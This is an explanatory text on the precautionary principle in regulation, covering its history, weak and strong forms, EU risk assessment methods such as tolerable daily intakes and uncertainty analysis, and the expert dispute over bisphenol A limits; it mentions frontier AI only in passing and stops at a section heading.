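# The precautionary principle in regulating new technologies, and its application to advanced AI

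## What the precautionary principle says and where it came from

The precautionary principle allows regulators to act against a serious threat from a new product or activity before scientists have established how large the threat is. The idea began in West German environmental policy in the 1970s and now appears in international environmental agreements and the treaties of the European Union.

The precautionary principle is a reason for regulators not to always wait for proof of harm before restricting a product, because waiting means risking harm to people in the meantime. For example, a company may want to sell a new sweetener. Rats that ate large amounts of it developed liver damage in one study but stayed healthy in another, and nobody has yet eaten it for twenty years. More research would take years, and the regulator has to decide whether to allow sales until then. If it allows them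 and the sweetener turns out to be harmful, people will fall ill who could have stayed healthy. If it forbids them and the sweetener turns out to be harmless, the company loses its investment and consumers lose a product that might have done them some good.

The same problem comes up with frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models with capabilities at or near the most advanced of their time. People who want early rules for these models invoke the principle because the harms they fear could be severe and hard to reverse, and because conclusive evidence might come too late to prevent them.

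### Hazard, risk and uncertainty

In everyday speech "hazard" and "risk" mean much the same thing, but regulators distinguish between them. A hazard is something that can cause harm, however unlikely. A risk is the likelihood and severity of harm from a hazard, given people's exposure to it. *Why a tiger is a hazard, but not necessarily a risk*, an explainer from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), illustrates the difference with a tiger, which can badly injure a person wherever it is but poses a much lower risk in a zoo enclosure than in the wild. Similarly, bitter apricot kernels are a hazard because they release hydrogen cyanide, a poison, when someone chews them, but a person who follows the consumption instructions should expect no ill effects.

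The European Union's general food law of 2002 defines risk by both the probability and the severity of a health effect, so a rare but deadly effect can be a greater risk than a common rash.

Scientific uncertainty is any limit in available knowledge that leaves the existence or size of a risk unsettled. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), the main EU guidance on the subject, traces it to five features of scientific work: the variable researchers choose, the measurements they make, the samples they draw, the models they use and the causal relationship they assume. Uncertainty can also come from a dispute over existing data or a lack of data. The sweetener has both problems, since the two rat studies conflict and there are no long-term studies in people.

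Economists often use "uncertainty" more narrowly. Following Frank Knight, who drew the distinction in the 1920s, they speak of "risk" when someone can calculate the probability of an accident and "uncertainty" when nobody can. Cousy (1996), in *The Precautionary Principle*, tied precaution to this narrower sense, arguing that a remote but calculable accident calls only for ordinary prevention. The wider sense fits the law better, because the international texts do not limit precaution to cases where the probability is incalculable. The best-known version of the principle uses the phrase "full scientific certainty", which a regulator still lacks if she can put a rough probability on liver damage but is not sure of it.

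### Who assesses and who decides

Risk assessment is the scientific estimate of a risk, which EU bodies make in four stages. Risk management is the political and legal decision about how to act on that estimate. EU food law treats risk management as a process "distinct from risk assessment", in which officials weigh policy options, consult interested parties and consider "other legitimate factors" besides the science.

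The European Commission treated the precautionary principle as part of risk management because it considered judging how much risk is acceptable to a society an "eminently political" responsibility. If toxicologists established that a sweetener would damage the liver of one consumer in a million, a minister would still have to decide whether that was too many, because no further experiment could settle the question.

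The Commission warned against confusing the precautionary principle with the caution scientists use when they assess risks. When toxicologists use animal studies to work out how much of a substance a person can safely eat each day, they build in a safety factor, and they make it larger where the data are poorer. The principle, in the Commission's sense, applies when the data are too limited even for this, for instance because scientists suspect a cause that nobody has demonstrated. Politicians then have to choose a response, which could be a ban, a public warning, funding for research or no action.

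The separation between scientific assessment and political decision is less clear in practice. A scientist who chooses a larger safety factor has already made part of the decision about how much protection to provide, before politicians consider the evidence.

### From West Germany to Brussels

"Precautionary principle" is a translation of the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in which *Vorsorge* means taking care in advance. The West German government adopted the idea in its first environmental programme, in 1971. According to Bobbert (2025), in *Environmental damage, climate change and the precautionary principle from an ethical perspective*, the government wanted to prevent future damage through planning instead of only reacting to damage already done. Forests dying from air pollution helped make precaution the guiding principle of German environmental policy over the following decade.

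Cousy recounts that the principle was at first a vague political maxim meaning something close to "prevention". In its 1976 environmental report, the German government went a little further, saying that policy should not only avert imminent dangers and repair damage but also protect the natural foundations of life and use them sparingly. Lawyers then did much to make the principle more precise. They distinguished *Gefahrenabwehr*, the averting of danger, from *Vorsorge*. In the legal sense, "danger" exists when damage is sufficiently probable. *Vorsorge* requires only a suspicion of harm and covers situations that do not yet meet that standard, because the harm may be far off or improbable, or because an emission may be harmless alone but harmful in combination with others.

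In practice, the principle lowers the standard of proof. According to *Precautionary principle*, a page from Germany's federal environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), the state does not have to be convinced that a risk is real. Plausible or serious indications are enough, and whoever is causing the suspected harm must then refute them. The state must still present such indications before the burden shifts.

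The European Commission dates the first international recognition of the principle to the World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982. Five years later, ministers from eight countries and a member of the Commission met in London for the Second International Conference on the Protection of the North Sea. In their *Ministerial Declaration* (1987), they accepted that they might have to control the most dangerous substances "even before a causal link has been established by absolutely clear scientific evidence". They also aimed to cut the total amount of persistent, toxic and accumulating substances reaching the water by about half between 1985 and 1995.

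The version most people quote dates from June 1992, when governments meeting in Rio de Janeiro agreed on the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Its Principle 15 closely follows a sentence that ministers had used in Bergen, Norway, in 1990, with one important difference. The Bergen text was about postponing "measures", and the Rio negotiators changed this to "cost-effective measures", as Environment Canada's *The Precautionary Principle in Environmental Policy* points out.

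European governments wrote the principle into their own law with the Maastricht Treaty, also of 1992. They added precaution to the three principles already in the treaty's article on the environment: preventive action, correcting damage at its source, and making the polluter pay. They did not define precaution, but Cousy inferred that they meant something different from prevention, since they named both. The same article requires the EU to take account of the available scientific data and of the potential benefits and costs of acting or not acting. The article, then numbered 130r, is now Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU).

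In May 1998 the European Court of Justice extended the principle beyond the environment when it upheld the Commission's ban on exports of British beef, imposed to limit the spread of BSE, or mad cow disease. The judges held that where the existence or extent of a risk to human health is uncertain, EU institutions may take protective measures without waiting for the risk to become fully apparent. They cited the environment article in support because it lists the protection of human health among its aims.

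In April 1999 the EU's member states, acting through the Council, asked the Commission for guidelines on the principle, and the Commission published its Communication on 2 February 2000. In a press release issued with it, the European Commission (2000) acknowledged that recent decisions, and failures to decide, had shaken public confidence because full scientific evidence did not support them. The Communication confirmed that the principle covers human, animal and plant health as well as the environment. Under the Communication, authorities may use the principle only after they have identified possible harmful effects and evaluated the available science, and only if the evaluation leaves the risk too uncertain to determine. They must also meet other conditions, such as proportionality, partly to prevent countries from disguising protectionism as precaution.

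### Weak, strong and super-strong forms

In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists from the United States, Canada and Europe met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and wrote a much more demanding version of the principle. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), the organisers' record of the meeting, criticises risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis for giving new products the benefit of the doubt. If a product later proves harmful, its victims have the hard task of proving what hurt them.

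Scholars usually treat the Rio wording as the weak form of the principle and the Wingspread wording as the strong form.

| | Rio Declaration, Principle 15 (1992) | Wingspread Statement (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of harm | "threats of serious or irreversible damage" | "threats of harm to human health or the environment" |
| State of the evidence | "lack of full scientific certainty" | "some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically" |
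| What follows | Uncertainty is no reason for postponing measures | "precautionary measures should be taken" |
| Cost | Only "cost-effective measures"; states act "according to their capabilities" | No mention |
| Burden of proof | No mention | On "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public" |

The key sentence in the Rio text is a double negative that rules out only one reason for delay, that the science is unfinished. A government can still decline to act because the threat is minor or because the measure would cost more than it is worth.

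The Wingspread text applies to any threat of harm, including small or reversible harm. It does not mention cost. The participants may have meant that protection comes first at any cost, or they may have assumed that governments would weigh costs. They called for examining "the full range of alternatives, including no action", which suggests some kind of comparison, but they did not say how much a lost benefit should count.

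The burden of proof makes the biggest practical difference. Under the Rio wording, the sweetener's regulator needs some reason to fear serious damage and then must find a measure worth its cost, perhaps a limit on the amount in soft drinks while researchers run a third study. Under the Wingspread wording, the company must make the case for safety. With the same two conflicting studies, it probably has not done so, and the sweetener stays off the market.

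The Wingspread participants did not say how much proof would be enough. Supporters of a super-strong form of the principle say that where significant damage is possible and the science is uncertain, nobody may go ahead until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. This standard is stricter than the one used in criminal courts, where proof beyond reasonable doubt still leaves room for a little doubt. No company could meet it, because someone can always point to an effect that the studies were too small or too short to detect. On a literal reading, the sweetener could never go on sale, no matter how many rats stayed healthy in tests. The Science and Environmental Health Network came close to this position in its own commentary, which insisted that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness".

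The forms did not appear in order of strength. The World Charter for Nature of 1982 already stated that activities should not proceed where people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. In 1987 the North Sea ministers set a very strict test for one narrow activity, dumping at sea. From 1989 they would allow it only if there was no practical alternative on land and international bodies had seen evidence that the material posed no risk. Such a test is easier to accept for waste than for a new technology, because society loses little when waste stays on land.

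EU law uses more than one form of the principle. For medicines, pesticides and food additives such as new sweeteners, lawmakers reversed the burden of proof and presume a substance hazardous until the company has done the scientific work to show otherwise. The European Commission refused to extend this reversal to all products and wanted authorities to consider it case by case. In most other areas, consumers and the associations that represent them must demonstrate a danger, according to *The precautionary principle*, EUR-Lex's official summary of the Communication.

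EU institutions still differ in how strongly they word the principle. Bobbert quotes a Commission summary in which uncertainty about environmental harm "allows or requires" protective measures before the harm occurs. She also quotes a 2025 European Parliament overview in which an action that might cause harm "should not be applied until further evidence is provided". Under the Parliament's wording, the action is blocked by default, and there is no mention of cost or of how serious the harm would have to be.

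## The four stages of EU risk assessment and the uncertainty in each

Before a minister decides whether the sweetener is safe enough to sell, scientists estimate what it could do to the people who eat it. For food in the EU, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the scientific agency created by the 2002 food law, does most of this work. Its experts work through four stages: hazard identification, hazard characterisation, appraisal of exposure and risk characterisation. The European Commission defined these stages in Annex III of its 2000 Communication and wanted authorities to attempt all four, as far as possible, before taking any precautionary measure. There can be unknowns at every stage, and each one makes the final estimate less certain.

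### Hazard identification

Scientists first ask whether a biological, chemical or physical agent can harm people. They work mostly from animal experiments, because good data on people are rare. They look for harmful effects that become more common or more severe as the dose rises, judge whether the same effects could occur in humans, and draw up a short list of effects to study more closely. But the European Commission pointed out that people may fall ill or die from a new agent, and doctors may be able to describe the illness, before anyone has identified the cause beyond doubt.

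The sweetener is already hard to assess at this stage, because one rat study found liver damage and the other found none. The second study may have used lower doses or too few rats, or the damage in the first may have been a coincidence. The sweetener may also have effects that nobody has looked for, such as effects on fertility. Expert bodies can disagree about whether a change in an animal counts as harm, as they have over bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics. Assessors can carry liver damage forward as a possible effect and record their doubts about it, without settling all these questions first.

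### Hazard characterisation

The next task is to find out how much of the substance it takes to cause the effect. Scientists start from experiments in which groups of animals receive different doses. For most substances they end with a tolerable daily intake (TDI), the amount that a person can take in every day for life, per kilogram of body weight, without appreciable risk. For pesticide residues and additives such as the sweetener, regulators call this figure an acceptable daily intake, but they calculate it in the same way:

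TDI = reference point / uncertainty factors

The reference point is a dose, taken from the studies, at which harm is either too small to detect or small by definition. Toxicologists traditionally used the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose at which a study shows no evidence of a harmful effect. Suppose researchers gave groups of rats 0, 25, 100 or 400 mg of sweetener per kilogram of body weight a day and then weighed their livers, because an enlarged liver can indicate damage. If only the rats on 400 mg had significantly heavier livers than the untreated rats, the NOAEL is 100 mg/kg a day.

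A dose of 100 mg/kg may still be harmful, because a study with few animals can easily miss a small change. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) puts the average effect at the NOAEL close to 10% for conditions that an animal either has or does not have, such as a tumour, and close to 5% for measurements such as organ weight. The NOAEL also gives companies an incentive to run weak studies, because small or insensitive studies tend to produce higher NOAELs, which could lead to a more generous limit.

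EFSA's Scientific Committee, which sets the agency's methods, has preferred another reference point since 2009, the benchmark dose. Scientists fit a curve through all the data and read off the dose that produces a small change of a size they have chosen in advance, say a 5% increase in liver weight. One of the curves that EFSA uses looks like this in simplified form:

response at dose x = a × [1 + (c − 1) × (1 − e^(−bx))]

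Here a is the typical liver weight in untreated rats, c is the factor by which that weight is multiplied at very high doses, and b controls how quickly the weight rises with dose. If the liver can grow by at most half (c = 1.5) and b is 0.0014, a 5% increase requires 0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.0014x)) = 0.05, which gives a benchmark dose of about 75 mg/kg. On the same curve, rats at the NOAEL of 100 mg/kg have livers about 6.5% heavier than normal, an increase the study was too small to detect.

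Because nobody knows the true curve, EFSA's scientists fit 16 models to measurements such as liver weight, using eight curve shapes, each with two assumptions about how individual animals vary. They average the results to get a range that contains the benchmark dose with 90% probability, and normally take its lower end as the reference point. If the range for the sweetener runs from 50 to 110 mg/kg, the reference point is 50. With this method, poor data usually lead to a stricter limit, because they widen the range and push its lower end down. If the range is very wide, though, the lower end may reflect the quality of the study more than the properties of the substance, and assessors may have to look for another reference point.

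The averaging method is fairly new. The Scientific Committee switched in 2022 to Bayesian statistics, which assign probabilities directly to unknown quantities and let assessors include knowledge from earlier studies. More and colleagues did not call for a general re-evaluation of older assessments, so limits derived from NOAELs or earlier benchmark methods can remain in use.

Whichever reference point they use, toxicologists must extrapolate from laboratory rats to the whole human population. They usually divide the reference point by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. The sweetener's TDI is therefore 50 / (10 × 10) = 0.5 mg per kilogram of body weight a day.

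Each factor of 10 has two parts. One allows for differences in toxicokinetics (how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a substance) and the other for differences in toxicodynamics (how the tissues respond to it). COT's *Draft guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (2026), a discussion paper from the secretariat of the UK's Committee on Toxicity, gives the values in EFSA's latest draft guidance as 4 × 2.5 for the step from animals to people and 3.16 × 3.16 for differences among people. The split lets scientists replace part of a default with data. If experiments showed that rats and humans absorb and excrete the sweetener identically, the toxicokinetic factor of 4 could become 1, the total factor would fall from 100 to 25, and the TDI would rise to 2 mg/kg.

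Other gaps in the evidence lower the TDI. If the rats ate the sweetener for only a few months instead of most of their lives, the draft adds a factor of 2, which halves the TDI to 0.25. If important studies are missing, assessors should first try to obtain them. If they can't, they may add another factor, but they must justify it each time because the draft sets no standard number for missing data. With good human data, they can drop the factor for animals and keep only the factor of 10 for differences among people.

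This draft would replace EFSA's 2012 guidance on default values. The Scientific Committee approved it for public consultation in February 2026 and expected to finish it that summer, according to the minutes, EFSA's *Scientific Committee 129th Plenary meeting* (2026). The draft keeps the overall factor of 100, by which assessors divide almost every reference point. This number is still partly a convention, and the draft recommends that an international expert group evaluate its scientific basis.

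### Appraisal of exposure

A TDI applies to the substance, whoever eats it. To find out whether anyone gets close to it, assessors need to know how much of the substance is in food, how much of that food people eat and how much those people weigh:

exposure = concentration in food × amount eaten / body weight

Assessors take the concentration of the substance in food from laboratory tests or from the levels a manufacturer proposes, and the amount of food people eat from dietary surveys. If the substance is in several foods, they add up the intake from each. The result is a daily intake in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, usually with separate figures for adults and children and for average and heavy consumers.

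For a new product such as the sweetener, the main unknown is how people will use it. Nobody has bought it yet, and manufacturers may put it into more foods than the applicant expects. Data can be weak even for familiar foods. In February 2026, researchers presented EFSA's Scientific Committee with a large European survey of how often people eat fish, which is a source of methylmercury. They warned that respondents had to recall what they had eaten over twelve months, and that 500 people per country were too few to give reliable figures for the people who eat the most fish, often the group regulators most need to know about.

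Where measurements are missing, assessors use default values. EFSA's draft uses default body weights of 70 kg for an adult and 12 kg for a toddler. COT notes that default values, unlike uncertainty factors, are meant to be typical rather than cautious. A value typical of one group can be badly wrong for another. The draft's high estimate for a formula-fed baby is 260 ml of formula per kilogram of body weight a day. A 70 kg adult would need to drink about 18 litres a day to match that, so a contaminant in drinking water could be a much greater risk for babies than for their parents.

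### Risk characterisation

In the last stage, assessors combine the results of the other three and estimate the risk. For a substance with a TDI, they can do this with a single division:

risk quotient = exposure / TDI

A quotient above 1 means that people take in more than the TDI. Suppose a food contains 20 mg of the sweetener per kilogram. A 60 kg adult eats 0.5 kg of the food a day, and a 12 kg child eats 0.3 kg.

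| | Adult | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetener eaten per day | 20 × 0.5 = 10 mg | 20 × 0.3 = 6 mg |
| Exposure per kg of body weight | 10 / 60 = 0.17 mg | 6 / 12 = 0.5 mg |
| Risk quotient with a TDI of 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 |

The child eats less of the food than the adult but has three times the exposure, because she weighs only a fifth as much. She is exactly at the TDI, so a slightly larger portion would take her over it. The result also depends heavily on choices made in hazard characterisation. For the same portion, her quotient would be 2 if the rat study were short and the TDI were 0.25, but 0.25 if scientists could justify a TDI of 2.

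The European Commission defined risk characterisation as an estimate of the probability, frequency and severity of harm, but a risk quotient measures none of these. A child with a quotient of 2 is not twice as likely to fall ill as a child with a quotient of 1, and she may well not fall ill at all, since her intake is still only one-fiftieth of the reference point. Scientists can say only that she has used up some of the safety margin they wanted her to have. This is often enough for a regulator setting a maximum level for a food, but it is much less useful to one who wants to compare the expected number of illnesses with the cost of a ban.

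Uncertainties from the earlier stages all affect this one number. The Commission therefore asked scientists to report, where possible, how reliable they consider the assessment, what remains uncertain and what further research could help. It also accepted worst-case assumptions where data were missing, though combining several of them exaggerates the risk.

### Carcinogens that damage DNA

Some substances never get a TDI, because a TDI makes sense only if there is a dose below which the body can cope with a substance without appreciable harm. Toxicologists do not usually assume such a threshold for genotoxic carcinogens, which cause cancer by damaging DNA, because in principle a single altered cell could grow into a tumour. Reducing the dose makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

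The Commission's 2000 text described scientists as refusing to set an acceptable intake for any substance "recognised as genotoxic or carcinogenic". EFSA now refuses only for substances that are both carcinogenic and genotoxic through a direct reaction with DNA. For example, a chemical that causes tumours only by irritating tissue for years can have a threshold and therefore a TDI.

Until 2005, according to the *Statement on the use and interpretation of the margin of exposure approach* (2025), the advice to regulators on genotoxic carcinogens in food was to reduce people's exposure. In practice this meant keeping levels "as low as reasonably achievable". The advice is sensible as far as it goes, but it is the same for a strong carcinogen that everybody eats and a weak one that hardly anybody does. A regulator with two such contaminants and money to deal with one could not tell from it where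 to start. In 2005 EFSA therefore recommended a method that takes account of both potency and consumption:

margin of exposure = reference point / exposure

A larger margin is better. The child who eats the sweetener has a margin of 50 / 0.5 = 100, and the adult has one of 300. With the usual factor of 100, a margin of 100 is equivalent to a risk quotient of 1. For genotoxic carcinogens, which cause cancer by damaging DNA, EFSA's Scientific Committee has looked for a margin of at least 10,000, measured from a benchmark dose in animals, before regarding a substance as a low concern for public health. If the sweetener turned out to be one of these, the child's margin would be a hundred times too small.

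Assessors sometimes use the same ratio for other substances when they have a reference point but too little other evidence to set a TDI. The Scientific Committee is revising its 2005 opinion to include newer methods and clear up ambiguities. In July 2026, a working group was still drafting the new guidance.

### EFSA's 2018 guidance on uncertainty

The factor of 100 covers only certain well-known sources of uncertainty, mainly the differences between animals and people and among people. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) gave EFSA a common procedure for dealing with the others. The procedure applies to all of the agency's scientific assessments, although EFSA introduced it more gradually for regulated products such as pesticides. In a preliminary review in July 2026, the agency found no need to revise the guidance (EFSA,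 *Scientific Committee 131st Plenary meeting*, 2026).

Assessors begin by looking for sources of uncertainty in the evidence and in their own methods. The guidance includes a checklist. Its items on evidence include missing studies, imprecise measurements, small samples and extrapolation from one population to another. Its items on methods include factors that a model leaves out, fixed values for things that vary, and expert judgement. Assessors must report the sources they find, preferably in a list or table.

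Assessors can leave out uncertainties that a standard procedure already covers. For example, the factor of 100 allows for the difference between rats and people, and measurement error is covered if the study followed the official test guidelines. Assessors have to evaluate the problem separately if the researchers departed from those guidelines or reported their work badly, or if there is reason to doubt that a default value suits the substance.

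Fixing the safety factor in advance partly answers the worry that scientists make a political decision whenever they choose one. If the same factor applies to a whole class of substances, nobody can adjust it to get a particular product approved or banned. Benford and colleagues also expect whoever writes a standard procedure to check how likely the procedure is to achieve what decision-makers want. But someone still has to decide how much protection is enough for the whole class.

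Next, assessors have to ask a question that has a definite answer, such as "Does EU toddlers' average intake of the sweetener exceed 0.5 mg/kg a day?" A large enough study could, in principle, settle that. "Is the sweetener safe?" has no definite answer, because people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about what counts as safe.

The assessors then estimate the combined effect of as many of the uncertainties as they can and express it as a probability. They use statistics where the data allow and expert judgement elsewhere. Experts who find it hard to give an exact figure can choose a range from a standard scale, which EFSA adapted from one that the UN's climate panel uses. For example, the scale describes a probability of 33–66% as "about as likely as not".

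| Term | Probability | Opposite term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 66–90% | Unlikely | 10–33% |
| Very likely | 90–95% | Very unlikely | 5–10% |
| Extremely likely | 95–99% | Extremely unlikely | 1–5% |
| Almost certain | 99–100% | Almost impossible | 0–1% |

Whenever assessors use one of these terms, they have to give the percentages with it, because readers may understand "unlikely" in very different ways.

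Rough probabilities can be enough for a useful calculation. Suppose the assessors judge that there is less than a 10% probability that the food contains more than 20 mg/kg of sweetener, and less than a 5% probability that the 12 kg child eats more than 0.3 kg of it a day. Her intake can exceed the TDI only if at least one of these amounts is exceeded. The probability of that is at most the sum of the two probabilities, so less than 15%. This holds even if the two uncertainties are connected, for instance because children eat more of the sweeter batches. The 15% covers only uncertainty about exposure, not the possibility that the TDI itself is wrong.

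*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018), a companion to the guidance, gave three main reasons for insisting on numbers. Words such as "low" are ambiguous. They also tend to contain value judgements that are not for scientists to make, as "negligible" does. Finally, many decisions depend on comparing quantities, such as an intake with a limit.

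When EFSA tested a draft of the guidance for a year, some of its own experts objected that there was often too little data to give a probability, and that subjective numbers were unscientific. The guidance replies that all scientific assessment involves judgement, including the choice of data, and that experts who know little can give a wide range. This is a good answer to the charge of false precision, but it does not show that the experts' probabilities are accurate. The guidance acknowledges that experts tend to be overconfident, and recommends formal methods of questioning them to reduce the problem. These methods take a lot of time, so panels are likely to keep them for the uncertainties that matter most.

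Assessors cannot include every uncertainty in a probability. For example, perhaps nobody has studied how the sweetener affects gut bacteria, and the assessors have no idea whether this matters. They then have to describe the gap in words, explain why they could not quantify it and state what they assumed about it. They must not call it "minor" or "unlikely to change the conclusion", because if they know enough to judge that, they can include it in the probability, at least roughly. Any probability they give depends on what they assumed, for example that the sweetener has no harmful effect on gut bacteria. No list of uncertainties can include the unknown unknowns, the problems that nobody has thought of.

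The Commission, national governments and other decision-makers choose how to respond to the remaining uncertainty. EFSA's *Uncertainty in scientific assessments*, a guide for the general public, suggests that they may lean towards precautionary measures when scientists are only 33–66% certain of a conclusion, unless new research could reduce the doubt. This is not a rule, and a minister may reasonably act on a much smaller probability if the harm would be severe. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim et al., 2019) states that EFSA is responsible for telling the public about its scientific findings, and the Commission for explaining its decisions.

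Sometimes the law requires a yes or no answer, with no probability attached. Scientists and decision-makers then need to agree on how close to 100% the probability must be, a level that the guidance calls "practical certainty". If the evidence falls short of that level, the assessors have to report that they cannot reach a conclusion. That keeps the sweetener off the market because it needs approval, but a product that doesn't need approval would stay on sale unless the authorities acted.

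## When expert bodies disagree about the evidence: bisphenol A

Competent scientists can follow the same four stages, with largely the same studies available, and set very different limits. This happened with bisphenol A (BPA), which manufacturers use to make hard polycarbonate plastic and the resins that line food cans. In April 2023 EFSA cut its TDI for BPA from 4 micrograms to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight a day. A microgram is 1,000 nanograms (ng), so the new limit was 20,000 times lower. On the same day Germany's BfR published a limit 1,000 times higher than EFSA's. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, also rejected EFSA's figure.

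Leist, Buettner and colleagues (2024), in *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*, an analysis by the German Research Foundation's food safety commission, collected the limits that the two food agencies had proposed since 2006:

| Year | Agency | Daily limit per kg of body weight | Effect behind the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | EFSA | 50,000 ng | Lower body and organ weights in rats and mice |
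| 2015 | EFSA (temporary) | 4,000 ng | Kidney damage in mice |
| 2021 | EFSA (draft) | 0.04 ng | More Th17 immune cells in mice |
| 2023 | EFSA | 0.2 ng | More Th17 immune cells in mice |
| 2023 | BfR | 200 ng | Lower sperm counts in rats |

### How EFSA arrived at 0.2 nanograms

EFSA called its 2015 limit temporary because its experts were unsure about effects at low doses. In 2016 the Commission asked for a full reassessment, which was published as *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* (Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues, 2023). Of the effects that the panel considered likely and could model, an increase in Th17 cells occurred at the lowest dose. These immune cells help fight fungal infections but also contribute to inflammatory diseases such as psoriasis.

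In the key experiment, from 2016, Luo and colleagues put BPA in the drinking water of pregnant mice and continued until the pups were three weeks old. They then counted Th17 cells in the pups' spleens. In females, the share of these cells rose from about 1.2% without added BPA to 2.1% at a dose of 4,750 ng/kg a day and 3.2% at ten times that dose.

EFSA's experts fitted curves to these data and looked for the dose that raises the share of Th17 cells by 40%. The lower end of their range was 530 ng/kg. They then had to convert this mouse dose into a human one. According to the measurements they used, a person's blood is exposed to about 64 times as much BPA over time as a mouse's blood after the same dose. A person would therefore need only about one sixty-fourth of the mouse dose for the same exposure:

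reference point = 530 × 0.0155 = 8.2 ng/kg a day

TDI = 8.2 / (2.5 × 10 × 2) = 0.16, rounded to 0.2 ng/kg a day

The 2.5 and the 10 are standard factors. EFSA left out the standard factor of 4 because the conversion had already accounted for differences in how mice and people process BPA.

The factor of 2, unlike the factors of 2.5 and 10, came from the uncertainty analysis. Three other effects had reference values only three to seven times higher than 8.2 ng/kg: changes in uric acid, in the egg-containing follicles of the ovaries and in sperm motility. For some further effects, the experts could not fit a curve to the study data. Each expert therefore estimated the probability that at least one harmful effect relevant to people had a benchmark dose below 8.2 ng/kg. The average estimate was between 57% and 73%, though individual estimates varied more widely. The panel considered this too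 high and halved the reference point, which reduced the probability that some effect had a benchmark dose below it to about 50%.

EFSA had proposed an even lower limit, 0.04 ng/kg, in a draft in December 2021. Sixty-two companies, agencies, scientists and other parties from 21 countries commented on it. The European Commission's *Re-evaluation of the risks to public health* (2023), a set of slides for a working group, lists what changed. In the draft, EFSA had looked for the dose that raises the share of Th17 cells by 20%. It switched to a 40% increase, which takes a larger dose, because people's immune systems vary and can adapt. It also redid the uncertainty analysis. The final limit was five times the draft limit, although both came from the same mouse experiment.

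Almost everyone in Europe exceeds the new TDI. EFSA estimated in 2015 that adults took in 100 to 400 ng/kg a day from food, or 500 to 2,000 times the limit, and that some children took in up to 900 ng/kg. Most of the data were from 2008 to 2012, and intake has probably fallen since, but the Commission had not asked for new estimates. EFSA concluded that intake was too far above the limit for such a fall to matter, and that BPA in food was a health concern for all age groups.

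### The objections of EMA and BfR

EMA and BfR accepted that Th17 cells had increased in the mice but doubted that the increase was harmful. Toxicologists call such a change an intermediate endpoint because it may be a step toward disease. They call the disease itself an apical endpoint. BfR pointed out that the mice were healthy and showed no inflammation. In a large US study, researchers gave rats up to 25 million ng/kg of BPA a day for two years, tested for more than 530 possible effects on the immune system and found no harmful ones.

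EFSA replied that the US researchers had not examined Th17 cells in mice. EFSA and EMA set out their positions in a joint report (EMA, 2023). EFSA used a World Health Organization definition under which a change can count as adverse before any disease appears. It cited newer mouse studies that found the same effect at similar doses, and research linking Th17 cells to psoriasis and some forms of asthma. EMA wanted direct evidence from the studies themselves that the change in the cells leads to disease.

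This is the central disagreement, and both standards have merit. EMA's is hard to meet for a disease that may take decades to develop, and people would keep eating BPA in the meantime. EFSA's allows earlier action, but it could lead to a strict limit based on a change seen in mice that never makes anyone ill. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority*, a commentary published in 2023, sided with EFSA and supported using early biological signs of chronic disease to protect people.

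The agencies also disagreed about whether the mouse results apply to people. BfR noted that the immune systems of mice and humans mature and regulate themselves differently, and that drugs against Th17 cells had failed to treat several of the diseases in question. EFSA cited successful drugs that act on the same signals, but acknowledged that these drugs work better against inflammation of the body's linings than of its internal organs. Neither set of drug results shows how a small amount of BPA affects a healthy person.

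In its *Draft Opinion on Bisphenol A* (2022), BfR had already criticised EFSA's selection of studies. With few exceptions, EFSA had considered only research published between 2013 and October 2018, and BfR thought it had left out better studies with different results for purely formal reasons. EFSA kept the time limits, but it explained in more detail how it had taken account of earlier research through its previous opinions, and it discussed some later studies in its replies.

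The key experiment also had problems. Luo and colleagues kept the mice in polycarbonate cages, which can release BPA, and did not test the feed for it. Leist and colleagues added that standard feed often contains soy compounds that act like oestrogen and can affect Th17 cells, and that the raw data were not available. BPA from the cages would presumably have reached the untreated mice too, so it cannot easily explain the difference between the groups. But it makes the true dose uncertain, and if the mice received more BPA than the researchers thought, the reference point is too low.

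The last major objection concerned how EFSA converted doses from mice to people. EFSA took its mouse figure from a study that measured BPA in the blood of only one or two animals at a time, and for only one hour after the dose. BfR preferred studies with more animals and 24 hours of measurements. It estimated the conversion factor at 0.19 to 1.56, with a median of 0.56, whereas EFSA had used 0.0155. BfR concluded that EFSA's choice of factor alone had made its TDI 10 to 100 times too low. EFSA kept its factor but accounted for the doubts about it in the new uncertainty analysis.

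BfR's criticism of the conversion is strong, but the conversion explains only part of the gap. If EFSA had used BfR's median and changed nothing else, its TDI would have been about 6 ng/kg (530 × 0.56 / 50), still more than 30 times lower than BfR's 200 ng/kg. Most of the remaining difference comes from the choice of effect and the treatment of uncertainty.

BfR's *Bisphenol A* (2023) based its limit on two studies in which rats had lower sperm counts after receiving BPA. BfR gave each source of uncertainty a range of possible values and combined the ranges statistically, instead of dividing by fixed factors. The resulting range for the safe daily dose was 140 to 39,000 ng/kg from one study and 200 to 78,000 ng/kg from the other. BfR averaged the two lower ends to get 170 ng/kg and rounded that to 200. The evidence on male fertility also conflicts, since some comparable studies found no effect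 even at 450 million ng/kg.

BfR's limit is still 20 times stricter than the one EFSA set in 2015. By BfR's figures, an adult who takes in 100 to 400 ng/kg a day gets between half and twice the limit (a risk quotient of 0.5 to 2), so some people might exceed it and others would not. BfR declined to say whether BPA was a risk to consumers without more recent data on exposure.

### The duty to publish a disagreement

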